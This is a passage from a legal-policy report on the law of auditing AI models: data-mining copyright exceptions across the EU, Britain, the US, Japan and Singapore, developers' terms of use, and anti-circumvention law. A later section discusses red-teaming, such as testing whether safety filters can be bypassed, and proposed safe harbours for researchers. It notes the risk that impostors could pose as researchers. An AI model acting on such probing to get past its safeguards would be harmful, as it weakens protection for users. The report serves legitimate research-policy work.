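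Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion, there was no evidence that Google had used the articles for training. Training also isn't an "online use" of a press article, which is all that the publishers' right covers. The questions were therefore hypothetical. An auditor who can't see the training data has the same problem as Like Company, which suspected that Google had used its articles but couldn't show it.

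The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discussed training anyway and concluded that, as a rule, Article 4 permits it. He warned that his answers to the hypothetical questions would sometimes be only a "provisional view", which he might refine in later cases. If the Court agrees that training is mining, it would be hard to argue that an audit isn't, because an audit is closer to the ordinary meaning of analysing text to obtain information. If the Court disagrees, auditors could still argue that they only analyse the works and don't build a product from them.

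His conditions would restrict auditors as well as developers. In Cornelißen's summary (*EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026), anyone relying on Article 4 must avoid obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, and must not bypass technical protection. A robots.txt file is a valid opt-out, and website terms may be too if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. A journalist or an evaluation firm would therefore have to respect nearly every common form of opt-out.

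Szpunar also considered how publishers could check whether developers respect their opt-outs, and pointed to the training-data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. But a publisher can't learn from a summary whether a particular article was in the data. An outside auditor might be able to find out more, but under Article 4 they would need the publisher's permission to copy the opted-out pages.

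The opinion mainly concerns chatbots that retrieve articles while answering a question. Szpunar would let them repeat the facts in an article, but not bypass a paywall or follow the article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original. Schrepel (2026) notes in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that the judges had started deliberating when the opinion came out, and that the case was still before them in mid-November.

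### The case for narrow exceptions

Rightsholders have good reason to worry about broad research exceptions. LAION qualified as a research organisation, but developers used its dataset to train commercial image generators. From a photographer's point of view, a company could avoid the opt-out and the licence fee by letting a nonprofit do the copying. The rule against preferential access doesn't prevent this if the nonprofit makes the dataset available to everyone.

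Eleonora Rosati, a copyright scholar at Stockholm University, argues for a narrow reading of the exceptions in a study that a music industry body commissioned. Rosati emphasises that a use resembling something in an exception's wording must also pass the three-step test in international and EU copyright law to be lawful. Under this test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder's legitimate interests. Rosati also doubts that AI training is the same thing as text and data mining, so an exception for mining may not cover everything a developer does.

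The sponsor had a stake in this conclusion, but the legal premise is sound because Article 7 of the Directive explicitly applies the three-step test to the mining exceptions. Szpunar also applied the test and found that it didn't require a different interpretation of the exception.

Biga argues that rightsholders lose less than they fear, because copyright still protects them against infringing outputs after training. He also thinks that talk of "balance" hides a trade-off, since any rule that makes data cheaper for AI companies reduces what data owners can earn directly. By contrast, the European Copyright Society, a group of academics, warned in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision in *Like Company* could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mostly foreign multinationals supply the AI, without ensuring that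 creators consent or share in the revenue.

Most of this debate is about companies that train models. The objections are weaker against audits, because an audit doesn't give readers a substitute for the newspaper. The remaining risks are leaks, which secure storage reduces, and lost income for publishers that sell licences for mining. A publisher can reasonably argue that an evaluation firm that charges its clients should pay for a licence. It has a weaker case against an unpaid researcher, and hardly any if it refuses to sell a licence to prevent the audit.

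## Do Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore give auditors more room?

Under EU law, a university can copy a million news pages to test a model even if the publishers have opted out, but a journalist or an evaluation firm needs the publishers' permission. Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore don't give publishers a statutory opt-out. Whether an auditor may copy the pages depends on the auditor's purpose in Britain and on a four-part test in the United States. In Japan it depends mainly on whether anyone will enjoy the works for their own sake, and in Singapore on whether the auditor had lawful access to them.

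### Britain: analysis for non-commercial research

Section 29A of Britain's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, which Parliament added in 2014, allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for "computational analysis of anything recorded in the work". The analysis must be solely for non-commercial research. The copy must also acknowledge its source unless that is impractical, as it would be for a million web pages. A contract term that forbids such copying is unenforceable.

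Unlike the EU's research exception, section 29A applies to any organisation and to individuals, so an independent nonprofit or an unpaid researcher can use it as easily as a university can. The research must have a non-commercial purpose, which a reporter at a commercial newspaper would have trouble showing and a firm that sells evaluations almost certainly couldn't. A university could also lose the exception if a developer paid it for a private assessment.

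The section sets no time limit on keeping the copy, but using it for anything else infringes copyright. So does transferring it to anyone else without the copyright owner's permission, even to check results. A British university therefore couldn't send its million pages to a colleague elsewhere without permission, though a German one could show them to a second auditor. The colleague might be able to work on the first team's server, since the section lets one person make a copy so that another with lawful access can analyse it. It is unclear whether remote access would count as a transfer.

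Section 29A is an exception to copyright only. Britain kept its own version of the database right after leaving the EU, with a separate research exception that is modelled on the narrow one in the EU's Database Directive and that a contract can override. An auditor who copies a British job site in bulk can therefore ignore a ban on mining as far as copyright in the advertisements is concerned, but may still have to obey it because of the database right in the collection.

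### Getty Images v Stability AI

The Munich court's ruling on memorised lyrics raised the possibility that an auditor who downloads a model's weights also copies the works inside it. In November 2025, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability had unlawfully imported it into Britain. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion wasn't one because its weights had never stored or reproduced the photographs.

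This makes it safer to download weights in Britain than in Germany, at least for now. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The High Court's reasoning also depends on its finding that the model contained no copies. A court that saw Llama 3.1 70B reproduce most of a Harry Potter novel might find that Llama does contain copies, without contradicting the judgment.

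The High Court never decided whether training on Getty's photographs was lawful. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had allegedly produced infringing images (MinLaw and IPOS, *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore’s Intellectual Property Regime*, 2026). Because of the block, an auditor who later reran those prompts would learn little about what the model had originally produced.

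Copyright applies where the copying happens, so a developer can train a model on unlicensed photographs in another country and offer it to British users. But a British evaluation firm needs the owners' permission to copy the same photographs in London to check that model.

### Britain's postponed reform

The British government considered changing this in a consultation that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The options were to leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, adopt a broad exception for data mining, or adopt one with an opt-out. The government preferred the last, which would have let an evaluation firm copy any page whose publisher hadn't objected. According to DLA Piper (2026), whether to keep or amend section 29A is one of the main issues in the debate.

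In March 2026 the government withdrew its preference. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026), there will be no immediate reform, and the government will gather more evidence and watch what other countries do before making new proposals. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concerns the use of copyright works to develop AI systems. Parliament could permit auditing, which is a different activity, without settling the dispute over training. The accompanying impact assessment, the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only illustrates the likely costs and benefits of each option and identifies where more evidence is needed.

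### Fair use and the purpose of an audit

American law has no specific exception for data mining, but the fair use doctrine allows copying without permission if the use is fair. To decide whether a use is fair, a court considers its purpose and character, the nature of the copied work, how much of the work the user took, and the effect on the market for it.

The first factor favours an auditor who copies news articles to test whether a model recites them, because the auditor's purpose differs from that of ordinary readers. The copyright statute also lists news reporting, scholarship and research among the purposes that can be fair, which helps the journalist. The second factor favours the auditor less when the copied work is a novel than when it is a news report, since copyright protects creative work more strongly than factual work, but courts rarely decide a case on this factor. Copying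 whole articles counts against the auditor under the third factor, but a partial copy couldn't show how much the model had memorised.

The fourth factor should also favour the auditor, because an audit doesn't replace the newspaper. Customers lost because of a critical audit shouldn't count against the auditor, since the Supreme Court has held that copyright protects owners against copies that replace a work, but not against criticism that destroys demand for it.

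Earlier cases support this analysis. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), four school students sued the company behind Turnitin, which stores students' essays and checks new ones against them for plagiarism. The appeals court found this was fair use, even though the company kept entire essays and made money from them, because it used them for comparison and not for what they expressed. A memorisation audit similarly compares a model's output with existing texts.

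The other important cases concern book search. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), university libraries had scanned millions of books so that users could find out which pages contained a word. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), Google had done this commercially and also showed snippets. The same appeals court ruled both uses fair. It accepted copying complete books because a search tool needs them, and it considered how well the defendants had protected the files. An auditor can make the same argument for keeping a corpus on a secure server and publishing short matches, but not for posting the whole corpus online.

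However, fair use doesn't override a contract, and American anti-circumvention law can make it unlawful to bypass a technical lock even if the later copying would be fair.

### Bartz and Kadrey

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a court in California held in June 2025 that training language models on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library was not. It also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. A university would therefore face little legal risk if it bought the 200 books that Cooper and colleagues tested, scanned them, and compared them with a model's output.

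The part of the ruling about pirated books is more awkward for auditors. The judge doubted that anyone could justify downloading from a pirate site what they could have bought. But buying books doesn't show an auditor what Books3 contained. An auditor who copied the collection for a single study and then deleted it would also differ from Anthropic, which kept its pirated books for any future use. These arguments are reasonable, but no court has accepted them. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement in the case required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. This protects the authors, but it also prevents anyone from later checking a model against those files.

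In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a different judge ruled that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, largely because the authors had presented too little evidence of market harm. The judge thought that authors with better evidence would often win, since a model can flood the market with competing books. An auditor's report on a model doesn't compete with the books in its training data, so this theory of harm hardly applies to audits.

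The court in *Kadrey* also relied on a memorisation test. According to MinLaw and IPOS's summary, Meta had trained its model not to produce more than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues likewise found almost nothing of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B, but they found very large parts of other authors' books. The court's finding may have been right about these plaintiffs, but it is weak evidence of what the models memorised from other authors.

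### What the Third Circuit decided in Ross

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Ross built a competing search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which nobody owns.

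To train it, Ross hired a company that wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The writers had turned thousands of headnotes into questions. A trial judge compared the texts and found that any reasonable juror would have to conclude that the writers had copied 2,243 of the headnotes.

The appeals court held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross's AI was not generative, so the court didn't decide whether training a chatbot is fair use. The ruling also doesn't bind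 the California courts that decided *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

The court counted a potential licensing market against Ross, but Mills overstates the holding by presenting it as a rule that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. According to Mills, the court found that the market for licensing headnotes as AI training text was developing fast, and that the absence of licences to outside companies didn't disprove this. Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on the headnotes.

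This part of the reasoning could hurt auditors. If publishers start selling licences to check models against their archives, they might argue that an auditor who doesn't buy one harms that market. The argument is partly circular, because there is something to license only if the auditor needs permission.

Most audits don't resemble Ross's business, but some commercial ones could. Suppose an evaluation firm copies a rival's questions and model answers, uses them to train its own automated grader, and sells the grader to the rival's customers. The firm couldn't defend the copying by arguing that the grader never displays the questions, because Ross's search engine never displayed the headnotes either.

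The two sides in the copyright debate read the ruling differently. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. But the court isn't hostile to fair use in general. In April 2026, it found that an online research platform would probably succeed with a fair use defense for copying building codes (Law360, *3rd Circuit*, 2026).

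### The cost of uncertainty

American law is flexible, but an auditor can't be sure whether a use is fair until a court rules. Even the trial judge in *Ross* changed his mind. He first refused to decide fair use by summary judgment and later ruled for Thomson Reuters (Sag 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*), by which time Ross was bankrupt.

An auditor who copied 200 registered books and lost an infringement suit would normally owe at least $150,000 in statutory damages, and as much as $30 million if the infringement was wilful. But a court must waive these damages if the auditor was a university or library employee who copied the books as part of the job and reasonably believed that the copying was fair use. An independent nonprofit that is neither a university nor a library would not get this protection for the same audit.

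The US Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training gives auditors some reassurance, though it doesn't bind the courts. The Office considered non-commercial research or analysis likely to be fair use if it doesn't let a system reproduce parts of the works in its output. The report's main conclusion, as Kochetkov (2026) summarises it in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, is that training generative AI doesn't automatically qualify as fair use.

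### Japan: copying without enjoying the work

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, permits any use of a work, as far as necessary, if the purpose isn't to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments" expressed in it. Counting a novel's words or comparing it with a model's output is not enjoyment in this sense. The article lists data analysis as an example of a permitted use and applies to companies as well as universities. Singapore's Ministry of Law and Intellectual Property Office group Japan with Singapore as broadly permissive towards AI training.

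The university, the journalist and the evaluation firm could therefore all copy the million news pages in Japan. Because the article permits use "in any way", they could probably also send the pages to a second auditor for analysis, but they couldn't let the public read them. Article 47-5 allows someone who supplies the results of computer analysis to show minor parts of published works with those results, which would help an auditor publish examples of memorised text.

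Article 30-4 doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. The standard example is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis, because copying it without paying deprives the owner of a sale. If a newspaper sells its archive as a dataset for mining, an auditor would probably have to buy it. In 2024, guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs extended this to some websites that block AI crawlers. Getting around the block could fall outside the exception if the site's owner also sells, or plans to sell, its content for analysis.

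A publisher's stated objection to mining isn't enough by itself. But the article doesn't void contract terms, so an auditor who has accepted terms that ban mining may be in breach of contract even if copyright permits the copying. The article also doesn't mention pirated sources. The 2024 guidance strongly advised developers against knowingly collecting from pirate sites, and an auditor who used Books3 would be taking a risk.

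The purpose test could also limit a memorisation audit. An auditor who reads a passage the model has recited, to confirm that it matches the original, is still checking the text and not enjoying it. But if the auditor also put the original novels on a website so that visitors could compare them with the model's output, some visitors would read them for enjoyment, and the exception wouldn't cover that purpose.

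### Singapore: a right to share for verification

Singapore has the most detailed rules for auditors. Section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for computational data analysis, which includes using a program to extract and analyse information from a work. LawPlayer, a legal database, reproduces the conditions in *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis*. The auditor must have lawful access to the work and may keep the copy, but may use it only for such analysis. The law ministry (MinLaw) and the intellectual property office (IPOS) confirm that the section covers commercial analysis.

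The auditor may also share the copy with others, but only to verify the auditor's results or for joint research on the same subject. Both the university with a million pages and the evaluation firm could send their copies to a second team to check their findings. British law forbids this transfer, and the EU's exceptions don't explicitly permit it.

The same rule might help auditors get access to a developer's training data. Training a model counts as computational data analysis in Singapore, so a developer that copied works there under section 244 could plausibly give an auditor the corpus to verify the results. It is unclear whether auditing a finished model counts as verification. But the developer could not cite copyright in those works as a complete bar to a confidential audit. It could still refuse for other reasons, since the section permits sharing but does not require it.

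Under Singapore's law, any contract term is void if it directly or indirectly excludes or restricts permitted data analysis (LawPlayer, *Copyright Act 2021 s 187*, 2021). The minister who introduced the law argued that leaving whole databases out of an analysis would make the results less useful or even biased. The argument also holds for audits, because a sample without the most restrictive publishers may misrepresent what a model learned. Bird & Bird's *Coming Up in Singapore* notes that the rule also covers a contract under foreign law if the parties chose that law wholly or mainly to evade the exception. The EU research exception has no explicit safeguard against such a choice of law.

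Pirated sources remain a problem. Someone who knows that a copy is infringing can use it only if doing so is necessary for a purpose that the government has prescribed. This restriction would apply to an auditor studying Books3, who would know that the books were pirated.

### Lawful access and the proposed reforms

The biggest uncertainty in Singapore is what counts as lawful access. Bypassing a paywall clearly rules out the exception, but ignoring a robots.txt file does not, because MinLaw and IPOS regard these files as voluntary. The Act also lists breaching a database's terms of use as an example of unlawful access, unless the term breached is void. An auditor therefore has to work out which terms are void, and many terms never mention data analysis.

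For instance, a news site's terms might permit only personal use, require users to go through an official interface, or ban automated requests that could overload the server. The personal-use term could count as an indirect restriction on analysis, which would make it void. The ban on requests that could overload the server is probably valid because it has a legitimate purpose unrelated to copyright, although a ban on all automated requests would largely defeat the exception.

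The Singapore Academy of Law (2026) examined these problems in January in *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception*. The report discusses evaluation and benchmarking as a stage of AI development and also covers outsourced analysis, which matters to auditors who rent computers. According to MinLaw and IPOS, the Academy thinks existing case law suggests that a breach of contract isn't "unlawful" in itself. It also raised the possibility that only criminal offences make access unlawful.

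If this reading is right, an auditor who broke valid terms could still rely on section 244, although the website's operator could sue for breach of contract. MinLaw and IPOS object that this reading would greatly weaken protection for rightsholders. Some of those they consulted want to amend the Act so that access in breach of a contract always counts as unlawful. The choice of which terms are void would then matter much more to auditors, because breaching one valid clause about how to use a website could turn a permitted copy into copyright infringement.

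The government asked for views between August and October 2026 on whether to leave the question to the courts, amend the Act or publish guidance. Guidance with a few worked examples would help auditors most quickly, but it wouldn't bind a court.

### The four systems compared

The table covers copying a corpus of published text for an audit. It leaves out privacy law and technical locks.

| | Britain | United States | Japan | Singapore |
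|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the corpus | Permitted for non-commercial research | Probably fair use if the copy doesn't replace the works | Permitted unless the purpose is enjoyment or the owner suffers unreasonable harm | Permitted |
| Copying it for a paid audit | Needs permission | Possible, but commercial use weakens the defence | Permitted on the same conditions | Permitted |
| Keeping the copy | Only for the same research | Depends on purpose and security | As far as the analysis needs it | Only for the analysis |
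| Sending it to a second auditor | Needs permission | No fixed rule | Probably permitted for analysis | Permitted for verification or joint research |
| Contract terms that ban the analysis | Unenforceable as regards copyright | Can be enforceable | The exception doesn't void them | Void |
| Using a collection known to be pirated | Lawful access is doubtful | Disputed | Risky | Not permitted, except for prescribed purposes |
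| Separate database right | Yes | No | No | No |

The differences from the EU are small for a university that works alone on free web pages. They matter much more to an evaluation firm, which has the clearest permission in Singapore and the least room in Britain. An auditor who expects a developer to dispute the findings also has good reason to prefer Singapore, because a second team can check exactly the same text there.

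### Do looser rules lead to more audits?

*Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?* (2015), by Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé, used counts of academic publications to test whether countries with looser rules produce more research that relies on copying. Data mining made up a significantly smaller share of research in countries where academics needed rightsholders' consent for it. Among those countries, data mining was less common where the rule of law was stronger, as one would expect if researchers were obeying copyright law.

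This is still a correlation. Countries with looser rules may also have more computer scientists, more research funding or better access to English-language journals, and a large data-mining community may have persuaded legislators to relax the law. The study also predates modern language models and covers data mining in general, very little of which is auditing.

Better causal evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US government let American publishers reprint science books under German-owned copyrights. Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser found that later scientific work cited these books more, largely because the reprints were cheaper. This shows that copyright can hold back research by making books more expensive. But the evidence applies less directly to auditors of free web pages, who can already read the text at no charge but need permission to copy it.

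Singapore's experience is too thinly documented to show whether its exception gives auditors more room. MinLaw and IPOS cite an article that called the exception a "game-changer" that gave businesses and researchers confidence, but the article appeared in December 2021, less than three weeks after the exception took effect. A year later Ratmelia (2022), a librarian at Singapore Management University, wrote that it "could potentially create new research opportunities".

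American universities produced many of the best-known audits, including those of LAION-5B and CommonPool and much of the work on memorised books. Fair use may have helped, but the United States also has more AI researchers and most of the leading developers. And if a European team avoids legal trouble by having an American partner do the copying, the American total rises without adding to the number of audits worldwide.

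A more convincing study would count audits that copied large amounts of protected text, before and after Japan changed its rules in 2019 and Singapore in 2021, and compare the trends with those in similar countries that kept their rules. It would have to separate universities from firms, because a looser rule on commercial use should mostly affect firms. It would also have to count audits that researchers abandoned on legal advice, which never appear in a list of publications.

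## Can terms of use and anti-circumvention law stop researchers from testing a model?

Researchers who audit a model's behaviour rarely need a copyright exception, but they usually need an account, and opening one means accepting the developer's terms. The developer can therefore restrict testing even if it owns no rights in the model's output. OpenAI's December 2024 terms, for example, gave users whatever rights the company had in the output but prohibited them from extracting it automatically or using it to build competing models.

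### What the terms forbid

Terms of service usually include a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with a model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the developer can close the account or sue. Several ordinary steps in an audit can conflict with typical terms:

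| What the auditor does | Term it may break |
|---|---|
| Sends thousands of questions to a chatbot's website by script | Ban on scraping or automated extraction |
| Checks whether the model will write hate speech or disinformation | List of forbidden content |
| Tests whether a safety filter works | Ban on bypassing protective measures |
| Trains a detector on the model's answers | Ban on using outputs to build competing models |
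| Tries to work out how the model is built | Ban on reverse engineering |

The ban on automated extraction does not rule out all automated testing, because developers also sell access through an API, an interface designed for automated queries. But the API may not behave like the public chatbot, which can have different instructions and filters. An auditor who wants to know what ordinary users see may still have to test the chatbot.

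It is often unclear what counts as a competing model. A university's lie detector, like the ones Goyal and colleagues trained, doesn't compete with a chatbot. An evaluation firm that sells an automated grader trained on a model's answers faces more risk, especially if the model's developer also sells evaluation tools.

Suing an auditor for breach of contract is not very attractive for a developer because it would have to prove the losses the breach caused. The social media company X brought a similar suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped posts for its reports on hate speech, and sought compensation for advertising it lost after the reports. A California judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

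A developer can close a researcher's account much more easily than it can sue, because it doesn't have to go to court or prove a loss. The researcher can then no longer repeat the test or check whether the developer has fixed the problem, and may also lose access needed for unrelated work.

### Seven developers in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in March 2024. Most had terms that prohibited much of the research that had uncovered flaws in their models. The table shows which companies had, to the team's knowledge, suspended accounts during public-interest research, and how the companies treated users whose accounts they restricted.

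| Developer and system | Known suspensions of researchers | Gave users some justification | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | None reported | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | None reported | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | None reported | No | No |

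Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended researchers most often. It repeatedly suspended the account of the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, without warning or explanation after he found that its images closely resembled existing works. He lost his subscription fee each time, hundreds of dollars in total. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, so he couldn't simply open a new account.

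Midjourney's terms also warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". An artist checking whether the model copies existing work could reasonably take this as a threat. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended if a user sued Meta for infringement over the model or its outputs. But Meta had released the weights, so researchers could test Llama 2 on their own computers without risking an account suspension. This was one reason so much of the research concentrated on Llama.

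The paper shows that suspensions happened, but not how common they were. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, and noted that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely. Their account of how the terms affected research comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, which they acknowledge leaves out people who never started an audit for fear of the consequences.

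The discussions suggest that restrictive terms affect what researchers test as well as whether they test. Some researchers chose milder problems or studied text instead of more provocative images. Others waited to see what a company would tolerate from someone else, or shared their findings only with close contacts. If this is common, published audits underrepresent the most serious flaws, even if developers rarely suspend anyone.

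### More recent policies

OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and extended its promise not to pursue good-faith researchers to "academic model safety research", although the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. Other developers have also made room for research, but at their own discretion. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy banned attempts to bypass a model's restrictions to produce harmful output "without prior authorization". Google's December 2024 policy banned circumventing safety filters but allowed the company to make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, among others.

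Such clauses help researchers who get permission. But to ask for it, auditors have to tell the developer what they plan to test, and the developer can refuse or delay. A possible exception also does little to reassure auditors who will learn whether it applies only after they publish a result that embarrasses the developer. Access by invitation has similar limits.

### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two public promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, would protect researchers from lawsuits if they acted in good faith and followed the developer's rules for reporting flaws. The developer would waive any conflicting terms for that research, treat the researcher's access as authorised under computer-misuse law, and bring no claim under anti-circumvention law. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make known that the research was done in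 good faith.

The developer could not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge it under their existing safe harbours, which were mainly meant for conventional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. A researcher who found that a model gave racist answers could not count on those safe harbours for protection.

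The second promise, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to suspend good-faith researchers, offer a transparent appeals process, and restore accounts it suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research because the results might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would avoid harming users, stop if they came across other people's private data, and report flaws promptly. They would normally keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

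HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a similar framework in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive conflicting terms. The promise covers only the company's own systems. A researcher who tests a bank's chatbot could therefore have a promise from the bank but none from the developer whose model the bank uses.

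Developers worry that people with bad intentions would pose as researchers. Someone looking for help with a cyberattack, for example, could claim to be testing whether the model refuses. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection under a safe harbour depends on what a person does, not on whether they claim to be a researcher. A person who breaks the law or ignores the reporting rules loses the protection, and the developer can still take them to court.

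This reply works well for the legal safe harbour, because a court can look at everything the person did, but less well for the technical one. A developer has to decide whether to suspend an account while suspicious queries are arriving, and someone who has already obtained dangerous instructions can keep them after losing the account.

The paper therefore suggests that universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would get its own access keys, so the developer could trace misuse to it and hold it responsible. Meta had already worked similarly with the University of Michigan on access to social media data. This would make impostors much rarer, but it would favour people with institutional backing. Southen, an artist working outside a university, might have struggled to find an institution willing to take responsibility for his account.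 An independent appeals process would help people like him more, but only after a suspension.

A safe harbour also can't waive anyone else's rights, so a novelist could still sue an auditor for copyright infringement, and a prosecutor could still bring charges. Generating certain images is a crime in some places whatever the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbours for that kind of testing.

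### When breaking the terms is not hacking

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. It allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. If breaking a website's terms were enough to exceed authorised access, a researcher who asked a chatbot a question the terms forbid could be committing a crime.

Two cases make it unlikely that researchers violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act just by breaking a site's terms of use. In the first, *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers, although the sites' terms prohibited false information. A federal court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking those terms wouldn't violate the Act.

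In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer who is entitled to query a model does not exceed authorised access by asking questions the usage policy forbids.

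The Court left open whether a contract alone, with no technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits. A researcher is also in a weaker position once the developer has closed their account and told them to stay away. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't bind private companies, and it covers research into security flaws rather than bias or false answers.

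Developers may also describe testing as hacking in disputes over other issues. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and quoted articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked its product. Such an allegation could seriously deter an auditor with fewer lawyers, even if it failed in court.

A researcher who defeats a computer misuse claim can still be liable for breach of contract. In 2022, an appeals court found that hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year, the trial court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

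### What counts as circumvention

Researchers face a separate risk under Section 1201, the American ban on circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. Circumvention means bypassing, removing or disabling a lock without the copyright owner's authority, for example by decrypting an e-book. The lock must require some information or process, such as a password or key, before anyone can reach the work.

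Congress wrote some permanent exceptions into the section, including one for encryption research. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. According to the office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), supporters of an exception must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works during the next three years, so showing that the research is valuable isn't enough.

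In 2023, the Copyright Office asked for comments on a proposed exemption that would have let researchers access generative AI models to look for bias, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Starts Rulemaking on New AI, Repair Exemptions* (2023). The proposal grew to cover research into AI "trustworthiness" more generally. An exemption already existed for good-faith security research, but a model that treats two groups of people differently doesn't necessarily have a security flaw.

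The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that an Office official considered the research outside the scope of Section 1201. The Register didn't dispute that the research was important, but concluded that the obstacles came from developers' control over their platforms. An exemption from Section 1201 would not stop a developer from closing an account or enforcing its terms.

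The Office also stated that common testing techniques don't violate the section, which helps most behaviour audits. A user who types a question into a chatbot is using the service through its normal interface, even if the question exposes a fault or breaks the usage policy. The user doesn't decrypt the model's code or gain access to its weights.

The refusal therefore helped researchers in one way, because an exemption might have implied that they needed one. But the Office's view doesn't bind the courts, and a developer could still argue that a particular test bypassed a real access control. The legal safe harbour would remove this uncertainty for anyone testing a model whose developer adopted it.

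Circumvention is more likely to be a problem when an auditor wants to inspect a model's internals. Suppose a manufacturer stores an encrypted speech-recognition model on a phone, and a researcher wants to decrypt it to learn why it makes more errors with some accents. That could well be circumvention. The security exemption would help if the researcher were testing whether attackers could hijack the phone, but probably not if they were only studying the accent errors.

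The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains that temporary exemptions apply only to the act of circumventing an access control and can't lift the separate ban on trafficking in circumvention tools. A researcher might therefore be allowed to bypass an access control but not to publish the software that does it, which makes it harder for a second team to repeat the audit.

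### The 2027 rulemaking

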